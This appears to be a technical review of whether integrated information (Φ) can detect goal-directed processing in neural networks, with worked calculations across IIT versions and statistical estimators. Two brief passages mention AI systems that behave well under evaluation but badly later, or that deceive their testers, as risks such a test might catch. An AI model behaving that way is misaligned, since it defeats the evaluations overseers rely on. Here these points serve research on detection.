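# Integrated information as a test for goal-directed processing in neural networks

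## Why might integrated information reveal goals?

Integrated information, usually written Φ (phi), measures how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. It comes from integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. Some researchers have since computed Φ for another purpose in simulated creatures and trained neural networks, and a few have suggested that it tracks agency, roughly the capacity to act towards ends of one's own. If they are right, an engineer could compute Φ from a network's inner workings to learn whether the network is pursuing a goal, without relying on its behaviour.

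Suppose a listener wants to predict what two people on a phone call, Anna and Ben, will say next. Someone who hears only Anna can guess a little about her next sentence, and someone who hears only Ben can guess a little about his. A listener who hears both can predict much better, because what Anna says next depends on what Ben is saying now. Integrated information is roughly this improvement over what the two separate listeners can predict. If Anna and Ben are instead reading aloud from different books in different rooms, hearing both doesn't improve the predictions, so the integrated information is zero.

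Integrated information theory (IIT) began as an account of consciousness, not goals. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, trace it to a hypothesis that Tononi and Gerald Edelman put forward in the late 1990s. Every conscious experience is unified and is also one of a vast range of possible experiences, so they proposed that the brain activity behind it should have both properties. The current version, IIT 4.0, still starts from properties of experience. Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024), in *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, point out that IIT considers only the connections inside a brain or controller and ignores its interactions with the environment. That makes it an odd starting point for a measure of goals, since most goals are states of the environment.

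### Networks, training and bits

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and sends out its own signal. In a feedforward network the connections form no loops, so signals travel from one end to the other and no unit can influence its own later state. A recurrent network has loops, so its present state depends on its earlier states and it can hold a memory.

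A new network starts with random weights. Training adjusts them in small steps that reduce the network's errors or, in reinforcement learning, raise the reward it collects by trial and error. To find out what training contributed, researchers need an untrained baseline, which is the same architecture with random weights, measured in the same way.

Information theory counts uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss carries one bit and two independent tosses carry two. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

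I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before X is known, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Let X be a unit that is on or off with equal probability, and let Y copy it one step later. If the copying never fails, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it fails one time in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits, and if Y does not depend on X, it is zero.

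Suppose two units, A and B, each start on or off at random and swap states at every step. A's next state comes from B, so A's present state carries 0 bits of information about it, and the same holds for B. The pair's present state determines both next states, so it carries 2 bits of information about them. Whole-minus-sum Φ, a simple version of the measure, subtracts the parts' total from the whole's, so the pair scores 2 bits.

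### Reaching a goal, seeming to have one, and choosing by outcome

The phrase "it has a goal" can mean at least three different things. A thermostat, a walker who has memorised a route and a walker with a map illustrate the differences.

One claim is that results alone cannot distinguish the thermostat, the walker who has learned "left at the bank, right at the church", and the walker with the map. The thermostat keeps the room near 20 degrees, and both walkers reach the station. Failure is no better a guide. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that an agent may consistently fail to reach a goal it is pursuing because it lacks the ability.

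Another claim is that behaviour does not always show whether a system has goals. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" treats a system as having beliefs and goals wherever doing so helps to predict it. A thermostat qualifies in a modest way, since "it is trying to keep the room warm" correctly predicts that opening a window will start the heating. Several researchers have built formal measures on this idea, but these measures can fail. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse in a maze where every path ends in a black hole. Random wandering and perfect pursuit look exactly alike in this maze, so the mouse's behaviour cannot show whether it is seeking the black hole.

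The remaining claim concerns internal processing, and says that the system selects actions because of what it expects them to bring about. If the road by the church is closed, the walker who memorised the route stops at the barrier, while the walker with the map works out that the next street also leads to the station. The thermostat is harder to classify because it does respond to disturbances. But if someone rewires its switch to turn on a cooler, it will go on cooling an already cold room. It follows a fixed rule that happens to reach the target under normal wiring, and nothing inside it represents what the switch does.

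A diagnostic use of Φ would have to detect goal-directed processing in this internal sense. Such processing also matters most for safety, because a system could behave well during an evaluation for reasons that would lead it to behave badly later. Arghal and colleagues looked for it directly in a language model navigating a maze, and decoded a coarse map and multi-step plans from the model's internal activity. The hope is that Φ, a single number, could reveal such processing even when researchers don't know in advance which map or plan to look for.

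### The argument from integration to goals

No single paper sets out the whole case in order, but it comes to something like this:

1. Flexible pursuit of a goal combines present input, memory and expectations about what each action would bring about.
2. A system can combine these only if its parts constrain one another.
3. Φ measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another.
4. Φ should therefore be higher in goal-directed systems than in others.

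The argument from expected outcomes follows from what goal-directed processing means, whereas the argument from memory is empirical and depends on the task. Arghal and colleagues showed their agent the whole maze at every step, partly so that memory would not matter. Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, describes a task in which memory does matter. A simulated agent has to catch falling blocks of one size and avoid those of another, using two sensors that detect only what is directly above them. The agent has to combine successive readings with its own internal state to tell a small block from a large one and to follow the block's direction.

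The weak point in the argument is the step from combining information to mutual constraint. Combining information requires several streams to meet somewhere, but it does not require influence to run in both directions. A feedforward network can receive the present input alongside a record of past inputs, work out the consequences of each available action layer by layer, and output the best one. Albantakis, who works within IIT, accepts that a feedforward network with enough units and updates could in principle solve any task, and IIT assigns such a network a Φ of zero. The link between combining information and mutual constraint is therefore at most an empirical tendency. When units are scarce and the task is complicated, a network with loops may need fewer units than a feedforward one, so evolution or training may tend to produce loops. Only experiments can show how often that happens.

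Causal Φ, the kind that IIT 3.0 and 4.0 define, measures mutual constraint by definition. It is calculated from what the system would do if someone set it into each of its possible states, and it exceeds zero only if every part both affects the rest and depends on it. Researchers estimate statistical Φ from activity recorded while a system runs. Whether it measures mutual constraint is an empirical question, because an outside influence that drives several units can make them look connected. The difference matters in practice because, according to Barrett and colleagues, nobody has ever computed IIT's Φ for a real physical system, and the published figures are proxies, not approximations.

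The conclusion is an empirical prediction, and the early evidence for it is mixed. Langer and colleagues trained simulated agents to drive round a track without touching the walls. They compared several versions of Φ with free energy, which in their setup measures how badly an agent's internal model predicts what it observes. Better prediction was associated with higher Φ, though sometimes only weakly, and the association was stronger in agents with larger models. *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) reports that, in networks of living neurons performing a perceptual task, a proxy for Φ was associated most consistently with belief updating, meaning how far new evidence changed the network's estimate. Its association with accuracy was weaker. The proxy rose and then fell over the learning sessions. If that pattern carries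 over to artificial agents, which is very uncertain, a network that has mastered its task could score lower than one still learning it.

Even if every premise were true, the argument would show only that goals lead to high Φ, which is not enough to infer a goal from a high score. The two units that swap states, for example, score 2 bits but have no goal. A high score would be good evidence of a goal only if high scores were rare in systems without one.

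### Who has proposed the link

The philosophers Desmond and Huneman (2022) make the most direct proposal in *The integrated information theory of agency*, a short commentary on a critique of IIT. They suggest that measures of information integration are easier to interpret as measures of agency than as measures of consciousness. They define an organism's goal as what it keeps trying to achieve by various means when its surroundings change. They compare this pattern to a bow tie, with the many possible states of the environment on one side, the many possible behaviours on the other, and a small number of goals as the knot that explains how the two connect. Since an observer can describe the pattern from outside, the theory would not have to explain subjective experience.

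The proposal gives less support to a test than its title suggests. Desmond and Huneman regard agency as an explanatory concept. In their view, we attribute agency as a strategy for making sense of complex behaviour, and someone who sees agents everywhere is explaining things badly. Their account therefore treats agency as something an observer attributes, and accounts of that kind already give some grounds for calling a thermostat an agent. Their knot also links the environment to behaviour, while Φ as IIT defines it concerns connections inside the system. They offer no calculation that relates the two, and it is not clear that the controller's Φ would be the right number to calculate.

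Das (2023), in *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, rejects their reading because it treats agency from the outside. Das wants to monitor what being an agent would feel like for a conscious AI system, assuming that such systems will one day exist. The argument starts from David Hume's description of willing as what we experience when we "knowingly give rise to" a movement or a perception. Das takes "giving rise to" as the mark of purpose. Because the causal flow inside a system gives rise to its later states, Das concludes that the system's causal structure is purposive and that Φmax (the Φ of the most integrated structure in the system) measures agency.

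Das then sketches how regulators might use it. Experiments could find the value of Φmax above which AI systems tend to become able to deceive their testers. Officials could then tie risk levels to such thresholds, much as the European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk. The detailed shape of the causal structure would show whether the system's purposes were altruistic or malicious. Das reasons that a conscious system cannot fake its own experience, even if it fakes its behaviour.

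This argument reads too much into Hume's phrase. It drops the word "knowingly", and without that word it applies to anything whose present state causes its next one, including the two units that swap. The scheme also depends on IIT being true as a theory of consciousness, so a reader who doubts IIT has little reason to accept the thresholds. Das concedes that the calculations become infeasible for any system complicated enough to be interesting.

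In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) set consciousness aside and use a statistical version of Φ to measure "selfhood", or agent integration. They ask the more modest question of whether this measure correlates with the reward that reinforcement learning agents earn. This can be tested empirically, but it concerns performance, and an agent could earn a high reward by following a memorised route.

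### What a usable test needs

A test based on Φ should rarely miss a goal-directed network. The most obvious networks it would miss are feedforward planners, because their causal Φ is zero however far ahead they plan.

The test should also rarely flag a network that has no goal. If few networks plan, even a test that seems fairly accurate can be wrong about most of the networks it flags. Suppose 10 of 100 networks plan, and a test flags 9 of those 10 but also a fifth of the other 90. It flags 27 networks, and 18 of them, or two in three, don't plan.

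A comparison with untrained networks is essential because loops alone can produce a high score. *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (2026) reports that untrained agents scored about twice as high as trained ones on a statistical version of Φ. Someone who measured only the trained agents could have mistaken structure that existed before training for a result of learning.

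The hardest part of the test is labelling networks as goal-directed without using Φ. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that an objective label exists. A tennis player's behaviour may fit both the goal of winning and the goal of winning by a certain margin, and on their view a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits the system. This objection has force against attempts to say exactly which goal a system has, but a test of Φ can use a cruder label. Researchers can build one network that searches through possible outcomes and another that looks up stored answers, match their behaviour on familiar problems, and compare their Φ. They can also block a familiar route, or reverse what an action does, and see which systems adjust without retraining.

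Researchers testing whether Φ detects goals cannot include Φ in their definition of a goal. Albantakis argues that a system needs integration before goals can be meaningful for the system itself. If researchers used that as their definition, every system with goals would automatically have Φ above zero, and the test would not show whether Φ detects them.

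## How is integrated information calculated?

To calculate causal Φ, researchers start from a table of the network's next state for every possible present state, including states it never reaches on its own. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, set out the current method, and a revised journal version followed in 2023. Given the table and the network's present state, the calculation has four steps:

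1. Find the previous state and the next state that the present state points to most strongly.
2. Cut some of the connections and measure how much weaker the pointing becomes.
3. Try every way of cutting, and keep the cut that matters least.
4. Do the same for every subset of the units, and keep the subset with the highest score.

The two units that swap states, A and B, are small enough to take through all four steps by hand.

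### The table of transitions

The transition probability matrix has a row for each present state and a column for each next state. Two on-off units have four joint states. Writing A's state first, with 1 for on and 0 for off, the matrix for the swapping pair is:

| Present state | Next: 00 | Next: 01 | Next: 10 | Next: 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
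| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An experimenter fills in a row by setting both units to the row's state and recording the state that follows. Observation alone could fail to show that the units are connected, because if both are off at the start, they stay off forever and the recording contains only zeros. For an artificial network, a researcher can calculate the rows from the weights.

The method assumes that time moves in steps and that, given the present state, each unit's next state is independent of the others'. The number of rows in the table doubles with each on-off unit added, so ten units need 1,024 rows.

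### What one state says about the past and the future

Suppose A is on and B is off, which is state 10. The next state is certain to be 01. To see how much of that certainty is due to state 10, the method compares it with chance, meaning the probability of 01 averaged over all four possible present states with equal weight. That is 1/4. The formula for the effect side is:

ii_e = p(e|s) × log₂[ p(e|s) / p(e) ]

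Here, s is the present state, e is a possible next state, and p(e) is the probability of e by chance. The logarithm measures how far s raises the probability of e above chance. The factor in front of it lowers the score when s could lead to several next states. For the swapping pair, the result is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 ibits (intrinsic bits). If several next states are possible, the one with the highest value counts as the effect of s.

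The cause side looks backwards, with c for a possible previous state:

ii_c = p(c|s) × log₂[ p(s|c) / p(s) ]

The first factor is the probability that c came before s, if every previous state was equally likely to begin with. Only 01 leads to 10, so the pair again scores 2 ibits.

Both formulas rest on a quantity called the intrinsic difference. For two probability distributions p and q, Langer and colleagues give it as:

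D(p‖q) = the largest value, over all states x, of p(x) × log₂[ p(x) / q(x) ]

The effect value is the intrinsic difference between the prediction from s and chance. The cause value has the same form but mixes forward and backward probabilities. According to the journal version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, the intrinsic difference is the only measure with three properties the theory requires. It is zero only when the system makes no difference, it concerns one specific state, and it grows when reliable units join the system but shrinks when purely noisy units do.

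Ibits and ordinary bits give the same value for the perfect swap, but different values once there is noise. If each copy independently fails one time in ten, the probability that 01 follows 10 drops to 0.81, and the effect value is 0.81 × log₂(0.81 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.37 ibits. The mutual information between the pair's present and next states is 1.06 bits. Scores in ibits and bits therefore should not share an axis on a graph.

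These values can fall even without noise. In *System Integrated Information*, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023) start with a network of four fully predictable units, each following a different rule. Its cause and effect values are both 4 ibits. When they give one unit the same rule as another, the network stays perfectly predictable, but two different pasts now lead to its present state. The cause value falls to 1.5 ibits and the effect value to 3.

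### Cutting the pair

The calculation so far does not distinguish a connected network from a set of independent units that each retain their own state. The method makes this distinction by cutting connections, which means replacing the signal each one carries with a random value, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Cuts have a direction, so the method can cut B's signal to A while leaving A's signal to B intact.

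For a given cut, written θ, the method repeats the two calculations above but puts the cut network in the place of chance:

φ_e = p(e|s) × log₂[ p(e|s) / p_θ(e|s) ]

φ_c = p(c|s) × log₂[ p(s|c) / p_θ(s|c) ]

φ_s across θ = the smaller of φ_e and φ_c

Here e and c are the effect and cause already chosen, p_θ is the probability after the cut, and negative results count as zero. The smaller value and the directional cuts together enforce the rule that every part must both affect the rest and depend on it.

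The swapping pair allows three different cuts. The cause and effect sides give equal values for each, so one column is enough for both:

| Connection cut | Probability of 01 after the cut | φ_s across the cut | Most it could be | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B to A | 1/2 | 1 ibit | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 1/2 | 1 ibit | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1/4 | 2 ibits | 2 | 1 |

The minimum information partition is the cut with the lowest ratio, and φ_s for the system is the value across that cut before division. Marshall and colleagues prove that the maximum possible value across a cut equals the number of connections it could sever. Dividing by this number matters in larger networks. If only a few connections join two large clusters, the natural place to cut is between the clusters, but separating a single unit might sever fewer connections in total. Without the division, the method would tend to separate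 single units and miss the boundary between the clusters.

In the swapping pair, all three ratios are equal, so the lowest ratio doesn't identify a single cut. The published rule is to break ties by taking the cut with the largest value before division. This gives the pair φ_s = 2 ibits, whereas someone who overlooked the rule would report 1.

Marshall and colleagues show how much a weak connection within a network can lower φ_s as a share of intrinsic information. In a symmetrical network of four noisy units, the share was 48.1%. When three units were tightly linked and the fourth only loosely attached, it was 10.0%.

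### Finding the most integrated subset

The method scores every possible system of units in a network, treating the remaining units as background. In the swapping pair, neither unit influences its own next state, so each scores zero alone. The pair scores higher than either unit alone, so it is a complex, the theory's term for a set of units that scores higher than any other set overlapping with it.

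The subset with the highest score can be as small as one unit. Marshall and colleagues built a network of eight units that included a symmetrical cluster of five. The cluster scored 0.12 ibits, but the highest score in the network, 0.49 ibits, belonged to a single unit that mostly followed its own previous state. Anyone reporting "the Φ of the network" therefore has to say whether the figure is for the whole network or its highest-scoring subset, since people looking for a goal rarely have a single self-sustaining unit in mind.

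In principle, the search should also cover different groupings of units and lengths of time step, because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the result depends on both. In practice, researchers nearly always take the units and the time step as given. Even then, the search for the minimum partition alone scales on the order of n factorial for n units, according to *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026).

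### The larger Φ

IIT 4.0 also defines a second number, capital Φ, which is easy to confuse with φ_s. Lowercase φ_s measures how integrated a system is, while Φ measures the total structure within a system that has already been selected for having a higher φ_s than any overlapping subset.

The sum has two kinds of entry. A distinction is a group of one or more units whose present state has both a cause and an effect within the system that survive cutting. A relation is an overlap between causes or effects that agree about the state of the same units. Each has its own φ, and:

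Φ = sum of φ_d over all distinctions + sum of φ_r over all relations

In state 10, A is on, which makes it certain that B will be on next, compared with a probability of one half by chance. It also makes it certain that B was on before. This effect and this cause each measure 1 ibit, so A forms a distinction with φ_d = 1. *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model* (2023) takes the same step for a two-unit network, replacing A's influence on B with noise so that B's next state becomes random. B, which is off, forms a second distinction by the same reasoning. A and B together don't form a third, because they determine nothing jointly that they don't also determine separately.

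The cause and effect of A's distinction are both "B is on", and this overlap is a relation. Its φ_r is the share of φ_d that falls on the overlap when φ_d is spread evenly over the units in the cause and effect. Here the overlap includes all of those units, so φ_r = 1. B's distinction has a matching relation. Adding the two φ_d values and the two φ_r values gives Φ = 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 ibits, twice φ_s for the same pair in the same state.

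These values were calculated by hand, and a published example provides a check on the procedure. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* includes a ring of six units, each of which correctly copies the one before it with probability 0.982. The paper reports φ_s = 1.74 and Φ = 7.65, computed with the integrated information software PyPhi. The weakest cut splits the ring into two halves of three units, and the steps above give φ_s = 1.747 and Φ = 7.65. The ring also tests the rule for ties. Cutting between the halves in one direction gives the same ratio as cutting in both, but a value of only 0.87 before division, so the published φ_s makes sense only if ties go to the cut with the larger value.

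The two numbers can differ widely. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* also describes a densely cross-connected lattice of six units whose Φ is 11,452 ibits, about 1,500 times that of the ring. Nearly all of that Φ comes from counting relations, of which the lattice has more than 1.5 million. A difference that large in Φ mostly reflects how many overlaps there are, rather than how firmly the network holds together.

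### A score belongs to a state

The calculations above were for state 10. The swapping pair has the same φ_s in all four of its states, but this is unusual. If A still copies B, but B turns on only if both units are on now, φ_s varies with the state even though the wiring stays the same. When both units are on, each depends on the other, and φ_s is 2 ibits. When both are off, φ_s is zero, because B would stay off whatever A did, so cutting the connection from A to B makes no difference.

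Describing this network with one number requires choosing an average. If the network starts in a random state, it settles with both units off three times in four and otherwise stays on, so the long-run average over many runs is 0.5 ibits, although no single run settles at that score. *On a Model for Integrated Information* (2010), which formalises an earlier version of the measure, weights each state by its probability at a given time. One could also weight all states equally, or use only those that an agent visits during its task. These choices can rank two networks differently, so a reported average means little unless its weights are also given.

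Φ also depends on the system's state. In a five-unit example from *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, switching one unit off barely changed φ_s but lowered Φ from its starting value of 22.26 ibits. Disabling the unit so that it could no longer turn on reduced Φ to 3.35 ibits, because an inactive unit still contributes to Φ through what it would do if it were on.

### Why values from different versions don't compare

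Tononi and his colleagues have revised the calculation several times. IIT 2.0 scored a state only by what it implied about the past. It used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, summed over all states. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi, 2014) introduced IIT 3.0, which counts both causes and effects. It builds the collection of all the system's "concepts", the forerunners of distinctions, and measures how much a one-way cut into two parts changes that collection. It measures the change with the earth mover's distance, which multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into another.

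IIT 4.0 returned to IIT 2.0's order of scoring the system before unfolding its internal structure. It also added relations, allowed cuts into more than two parts, and introduced the intrinsic difference. Finally, it redefined Φ as the sum of all distinctions and relations, whereas in IIT 3.0 Φ reflected only the concepts that the weakest cut disturbed.

The yardsticks alone are enough to spoil a comparison. The table applies each one to a single on-off unit, measuring the gap between a prediction and a fair coin toss:

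| Version | Looks at | Measure of difference | Certain prediction | 90% prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIT 2.0 | Causes | Kullback–Leibler divergence | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| IIT 3.0 | Causes and effects | Earth mover's distance | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| IIT 4.0 | Causes and effects | Intrinsic difference | 1.00 | 0.76 |

There is no fixed conversion factor between the columns. Lowering a prediction's certainty from 100% to 90% reduces the score by nearly half under the first measure and by a fifth under the second.

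Even calculations labeled "IIT 4.0" can differ. In the 2022 preprint, Albantakis and colleagues held all units outside the system fixed in their present state. In the journal version, they still did so for effects, but for causes they worked out which earlier states of the outside units were likely. Between the two versions, φ_s for one unit in the same three-unit example fell from 0.06 to 0.04. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) proposes defining φ_s as the smallest of four quantities instead of two. Researchers have used PyPhi for both IIT 3.0 and IIT 4.0, so readers can't tell which calculation was used if a paper reports only that it "computed Φ with PyPhi".

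### What never enters the calculation

The procedure has two inputs, the matrix and the network's present state. Neither contains a reward, a target, or any record of how well the network performed. The environment appears only as background or as the cause of the present state.

A system's φ_s and Φ can't be used to determine which outcome the system pursues. Suppose a small robot steers towards a light, and someone crosses the wires between its controller and its motors so that it steers away instead. The controller's own matrix is unchanged, so its φ_s and Φ in any given state are unchanged too.

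These values also can't be determined from a system's behavior alone. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* compares three small circuits that count eight coins and then open a toll gate. All three respond identically to every sequence of coins and step through the same cycle of eight internal states. They differ only in the wiring between their three units. Two of the circuits have a φ_s of 2 ibits, but their Φ values are 21.01 and 3.64. The third has a φ_s of zero.

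The calculation's baseline for chance gives equal weight to every possible state of the system, including combinations of signals that its surroundings would never produce. An agent that is good at its task may use only a handful of these states. Equal weighting suits a theory about what a system is in itself, but in a test for goals it means that part of the score comes from behaviour the agent never shows.

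If Φ is informative about goals, it must be because a task favours certain wiring. The matrix would record that wiring but not the reason for it. Marshall and colleagues leave open which environments favour a high φ_s.

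## How is integrated information estimated from recorded activity?

Calculating integrated information exactly requires a table with one row for every state of the network. Pigozzi and Levin measured a hidden layer of 64 units in each of their agents. Even if each unit could only be on or off, the table would have about 18 quintillion rows. The units' activations are continuous, so no finite table could list all their states. Studies of trained networks therefore almost always use statistical Φ, which is based on how well the activity at each recorded moment predicts the activity at the next.

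The methods for estimating integrated information from recorded activity come from neuroscience. In *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, Barrett and Seth (2011) pointed out that the measure then in use worked only for systems with discrete states, which are unusual in biology. They proposed replacements that could be computed from recordings.

### What a recording leaves out

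If the swapping pair starts with both units on or both off, it stays that way. Two unconnected units that each copy only their own previous state produce the same recordings from those starts. Any statistic computed from these recordings is therefore the same for both pairs, even though causal φ_s is 2 ibits for the swapping pair and zero for the unconnected pair.

Recordings of trained agents have similar gaps. For example, if a walking robot never falls, its recordings don't show how its network would respond to falling. *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) explains that the results can describe causes if researchers obtain the probabilities by setting the system's state and some further conditions hold, but that probabilities obtained by observation show only how well one thing predicts another.

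A feedforward network has a causal Φ of zero, but its statistical Φ can be positive. Pigozzi and Levin measured feedforward agents as well as recurrent ones. In the feedforward agents, hidden activity depends only on the current observation, so it can affect the next step's hidden activity only through the agent's action and the world's response. Successive hidden states still predict one another, partly because the world changes smoothly. A swinging pendulum, for example, moves only a little between steps, so some of the network's statistical Φ may be due to the pendulum's motion.

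Recordings do have one advantage over causal Φ in a test for goals: they weight states by how often the agent visits them.

### Whole-minus-sum Φ

The simplest statistical version is whole-minus-sum Φ, which subtracts what each part's present state reveals about its own future from what the whole's reveals. For a system X made of parts A and B, it is:

Φ_WMS = I(X_t ; X_t+1) − I(A_t ; A_t+1) − I(B_t ; B_t+1)

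Three cases with two on-off units, beginning with the familiar swapping pair, show how the measure behaves:

| Pair | States visited | Whole | A alone | B alone | Φ_WMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping: each copies the other | All four, equally often | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Self-copying: each copies itself | All four, equally often | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Matched: each copies itself | Only 00 and 11, equally often | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 bit |

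The formula gives the desired results for the swapping and self-copying pairs, but not for the matched pair. The matched pair's two units always agree, so the pair's state holds only one bit. Each unit carries that same bit into the future, so the formula subtracts it twice.

A score of −1 is hard to interpret. The matched units are not connected to each other, and neither are the self-copying units, but their scores differ because they visit different states. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) compares many candidate measures and gives whole-minus-sum Φ the highest rating for ease of computation and the lowest for ease of interpretation. It notes that the measure can be negative and can differ from zero when the parts don't interact, and the matched pair shows both faults.

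### Sixteen kinds of information

Correcting the measure requires finding the information that the formula subtracts twice. Partial information decomposition provides the tools for this by sorting the information two sources provide about a target into three kinds. Redundant information is available from either source alone. Unique information is available from only one of them. Synergistic information is available only from both together, as when a safe opens only with two keys.

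*Beyond integrated information* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2019) extended this to systems that change over time, and called the result integrated information decomposition, or ΦID. In a system with two parts, A and B, information can be redundant, unique to A, unique to B, or synergistic now, and can take any of the same four forms at the next step, which gives sixteen components. For instance, "redundant → synergistic" is information that either part carries now but that only the two parts together carry at the next step.

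All sixteen add up to the information that the whole carries about its future. A's information about its own future consists of the four components in which the information is available from A both now and next: redundant → redundant, redundant → unique to A, unique to A → redundant, and unique to A → unique to A. B has a matching four. Subtracting both sets from the whole gives:

| Now ↓ Next → | Redundant | Unique to A | Unique to B | Synergistic |
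|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Unique to A | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Unique to B | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Synergistic | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Each entry is the net number of times a component counts towards whole-minus-sum Φ. Nine components count once. The redundant → redundant component belongs to both parts' sets, so the formula adds it once and subtracts it twice, for a net count of −1. It is the only component present in the matched pair.

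Revised Φ, written Φ_R, adds this component back and so equals the sum of the nine. Calculating it requires one more decision, because information theory doesn't settle how much of what two parts reveal is "the same" information. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a unified taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition*, use the smallest of the four links between a part now and a part next:

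Φ_R = Φ_WMS + the smallest of I(A_t ; A_t+1), I(A_t ; B_t+1), I(B_t ; A_t+1) and I(B_t ; B_t+1)

In the matched pair, all four links carry 1 bit, so Φ_R = −1 + 1 = 0. In each of the other two pairs, at least one link carries 0 bits, so Φ_R stays at 2 bits for the swapping pair and 0 for the self-copying pair.

The same problem arises with continuous signals. Mediano and colleagues describe two signals, each of whose next values is 0.4 times the sum of both present values, plus random noise. The noise reaching one signal may be correlated with the noise reaching the other. Working through the formulas, the pair's present carries about 0.74 bits about its next state whatever that correlation is, but the other figures change:

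| Correlation of the noise | Each signal about its own future | Φ_WMS | Φ_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | −0.65 | 0.05 |

Φ_R removes the double subtraction and stays positive, as it was revised to do. But it still isn't a measure of wiring, because it falls by almost 90% while the coupling between the signals stays the same. In an agent, a sensor that feeds both halves of the network could have the same effect as the shared noise.

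The correction can also reverse a conclusion. When Mediano and colleagues varied the strength of the connections between regions in a simulation of whole-brain activity, whole-minus-sum Φ turned sharply negative at about the strength where Φ_R peaked.

### Decoupling and downward causation

Equal scores can hide very different behaviour. Mediano and colleagues give three pairs of units, all started at random, that each have a whole-minus-sum Φ of 1 bit and only one component above zero:

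| Pair | What happens next | Component | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way copy | B copies A, and A's next state is random | Unique to A → unique to B | Transfer |
| Exclusive-or | A turns on if exactly one unit is on now, and B's next state is random | Synergistic → unique to A | Downward causation |
| Parity-preserving | Both next states are random, except that an odd number of active units stays odd and an even number stays even | Synergistic → synergistic | Decoupling |

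Downward causation covers the three components in which the joint state predicts the future states of individual parts. In the exclusive-or pair, the two units' present states together determine A's next state, but neither helps predict it alone. Downward causation here means only that A responds to a combination of two inputs, although the name suggests that the whole acts on its parts.

Decoupling is the component in which the parts' joint state predicts their next joint state without predicting anything about either part separately. In the parity-preserving pair, each unit viewed alone looks like a series of coin tosses, but the current state of both units together determines whether the number of active units will be odd at the next step.

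*Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* divides the nine components of Φ_R into one for decoupling, three for downward causation and five that start from the parts. Pigozzi and Levin describe their measure as decoupling plus downward causation, which covers only four of the nine. The one-way copy would score 1 bit with all nine components and zero with those four. *Perspective Latents* sums all nine using code adapted from Pigozzi and Levin's, so their figures may come from a broader calculation than the one they describe.

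The rule for redundancy also affects the groups, because it takes the smaller of two amounts whether or not they measure the same information. In the swapping pair, A and B each carry a different bit about the pair's next state, but the rule counts these as one bit of shared information. With this value, the sixteen equations give the swapping pair 2 bits of decoupling and −1 bit of downward causation, even though each unit only copies the other. The total, Φ_R, is still 2 bits.

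That suggests the total is more trustworthy than its breakdown. Mediano and colleagues found some support for the total when they computed Φ_R for 1,053 datasets, from brain scans to the brightness of stars, under two redundancy rules. The two rules ranked the datasets very similarly, with a correlation of 0.95.

### Two other versions used with agents

With more than two units, researchers must also choose where to divide the system. Atomic Φ avoids the search for the weakest cut by treating every unit as a separate part. This is quick to compute, but it can make separate systems look like one. For example, if two swapping pairs have no connection between them, dividing the four units into single units gives a whole-minus-sum Φ of 4 − 0 = 4 bits. Dividing them into the two pairs gives 4 − (2 + 2) = 0, which is correct because the four units don't form a single system.

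Langer and colleagues use an information-geometric measure. It asks how far the system's behaviour is from the nearest system in which no unit influences any other. The answer reduces to a sum over units:

Φ_T = sum over units i of I(X_i at t+1 ; the other units at t | X_i at t, W at t)

The vertical bar means "once these are known", and W stands for outside influences, which in their agents are the actions. Each term measures how much the other units improve a prediction of unit i's next state, beyond what its own present state and the outside influences provide. No term can be negative. The swapping pair scores 2, and the self-copying and matched pairs both score 0.

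Including W guards against mistaking a common input for a connection, as long as the researchers have recorded that input. It can't make up for activity missing from the recording. If the swapping pair only ever visits 00 and 11, B adds no information beyond A, and Φ_T is zero despite the two connections.

### From continuous activations to one number

Trained networks have many units, but ΦID is practical mainly for two variables, so *Perspective Latents* and Pigozzi and Levin both reduce the whole network to two signals. They follow nearly the same procedure, and each step assumes something about the network.

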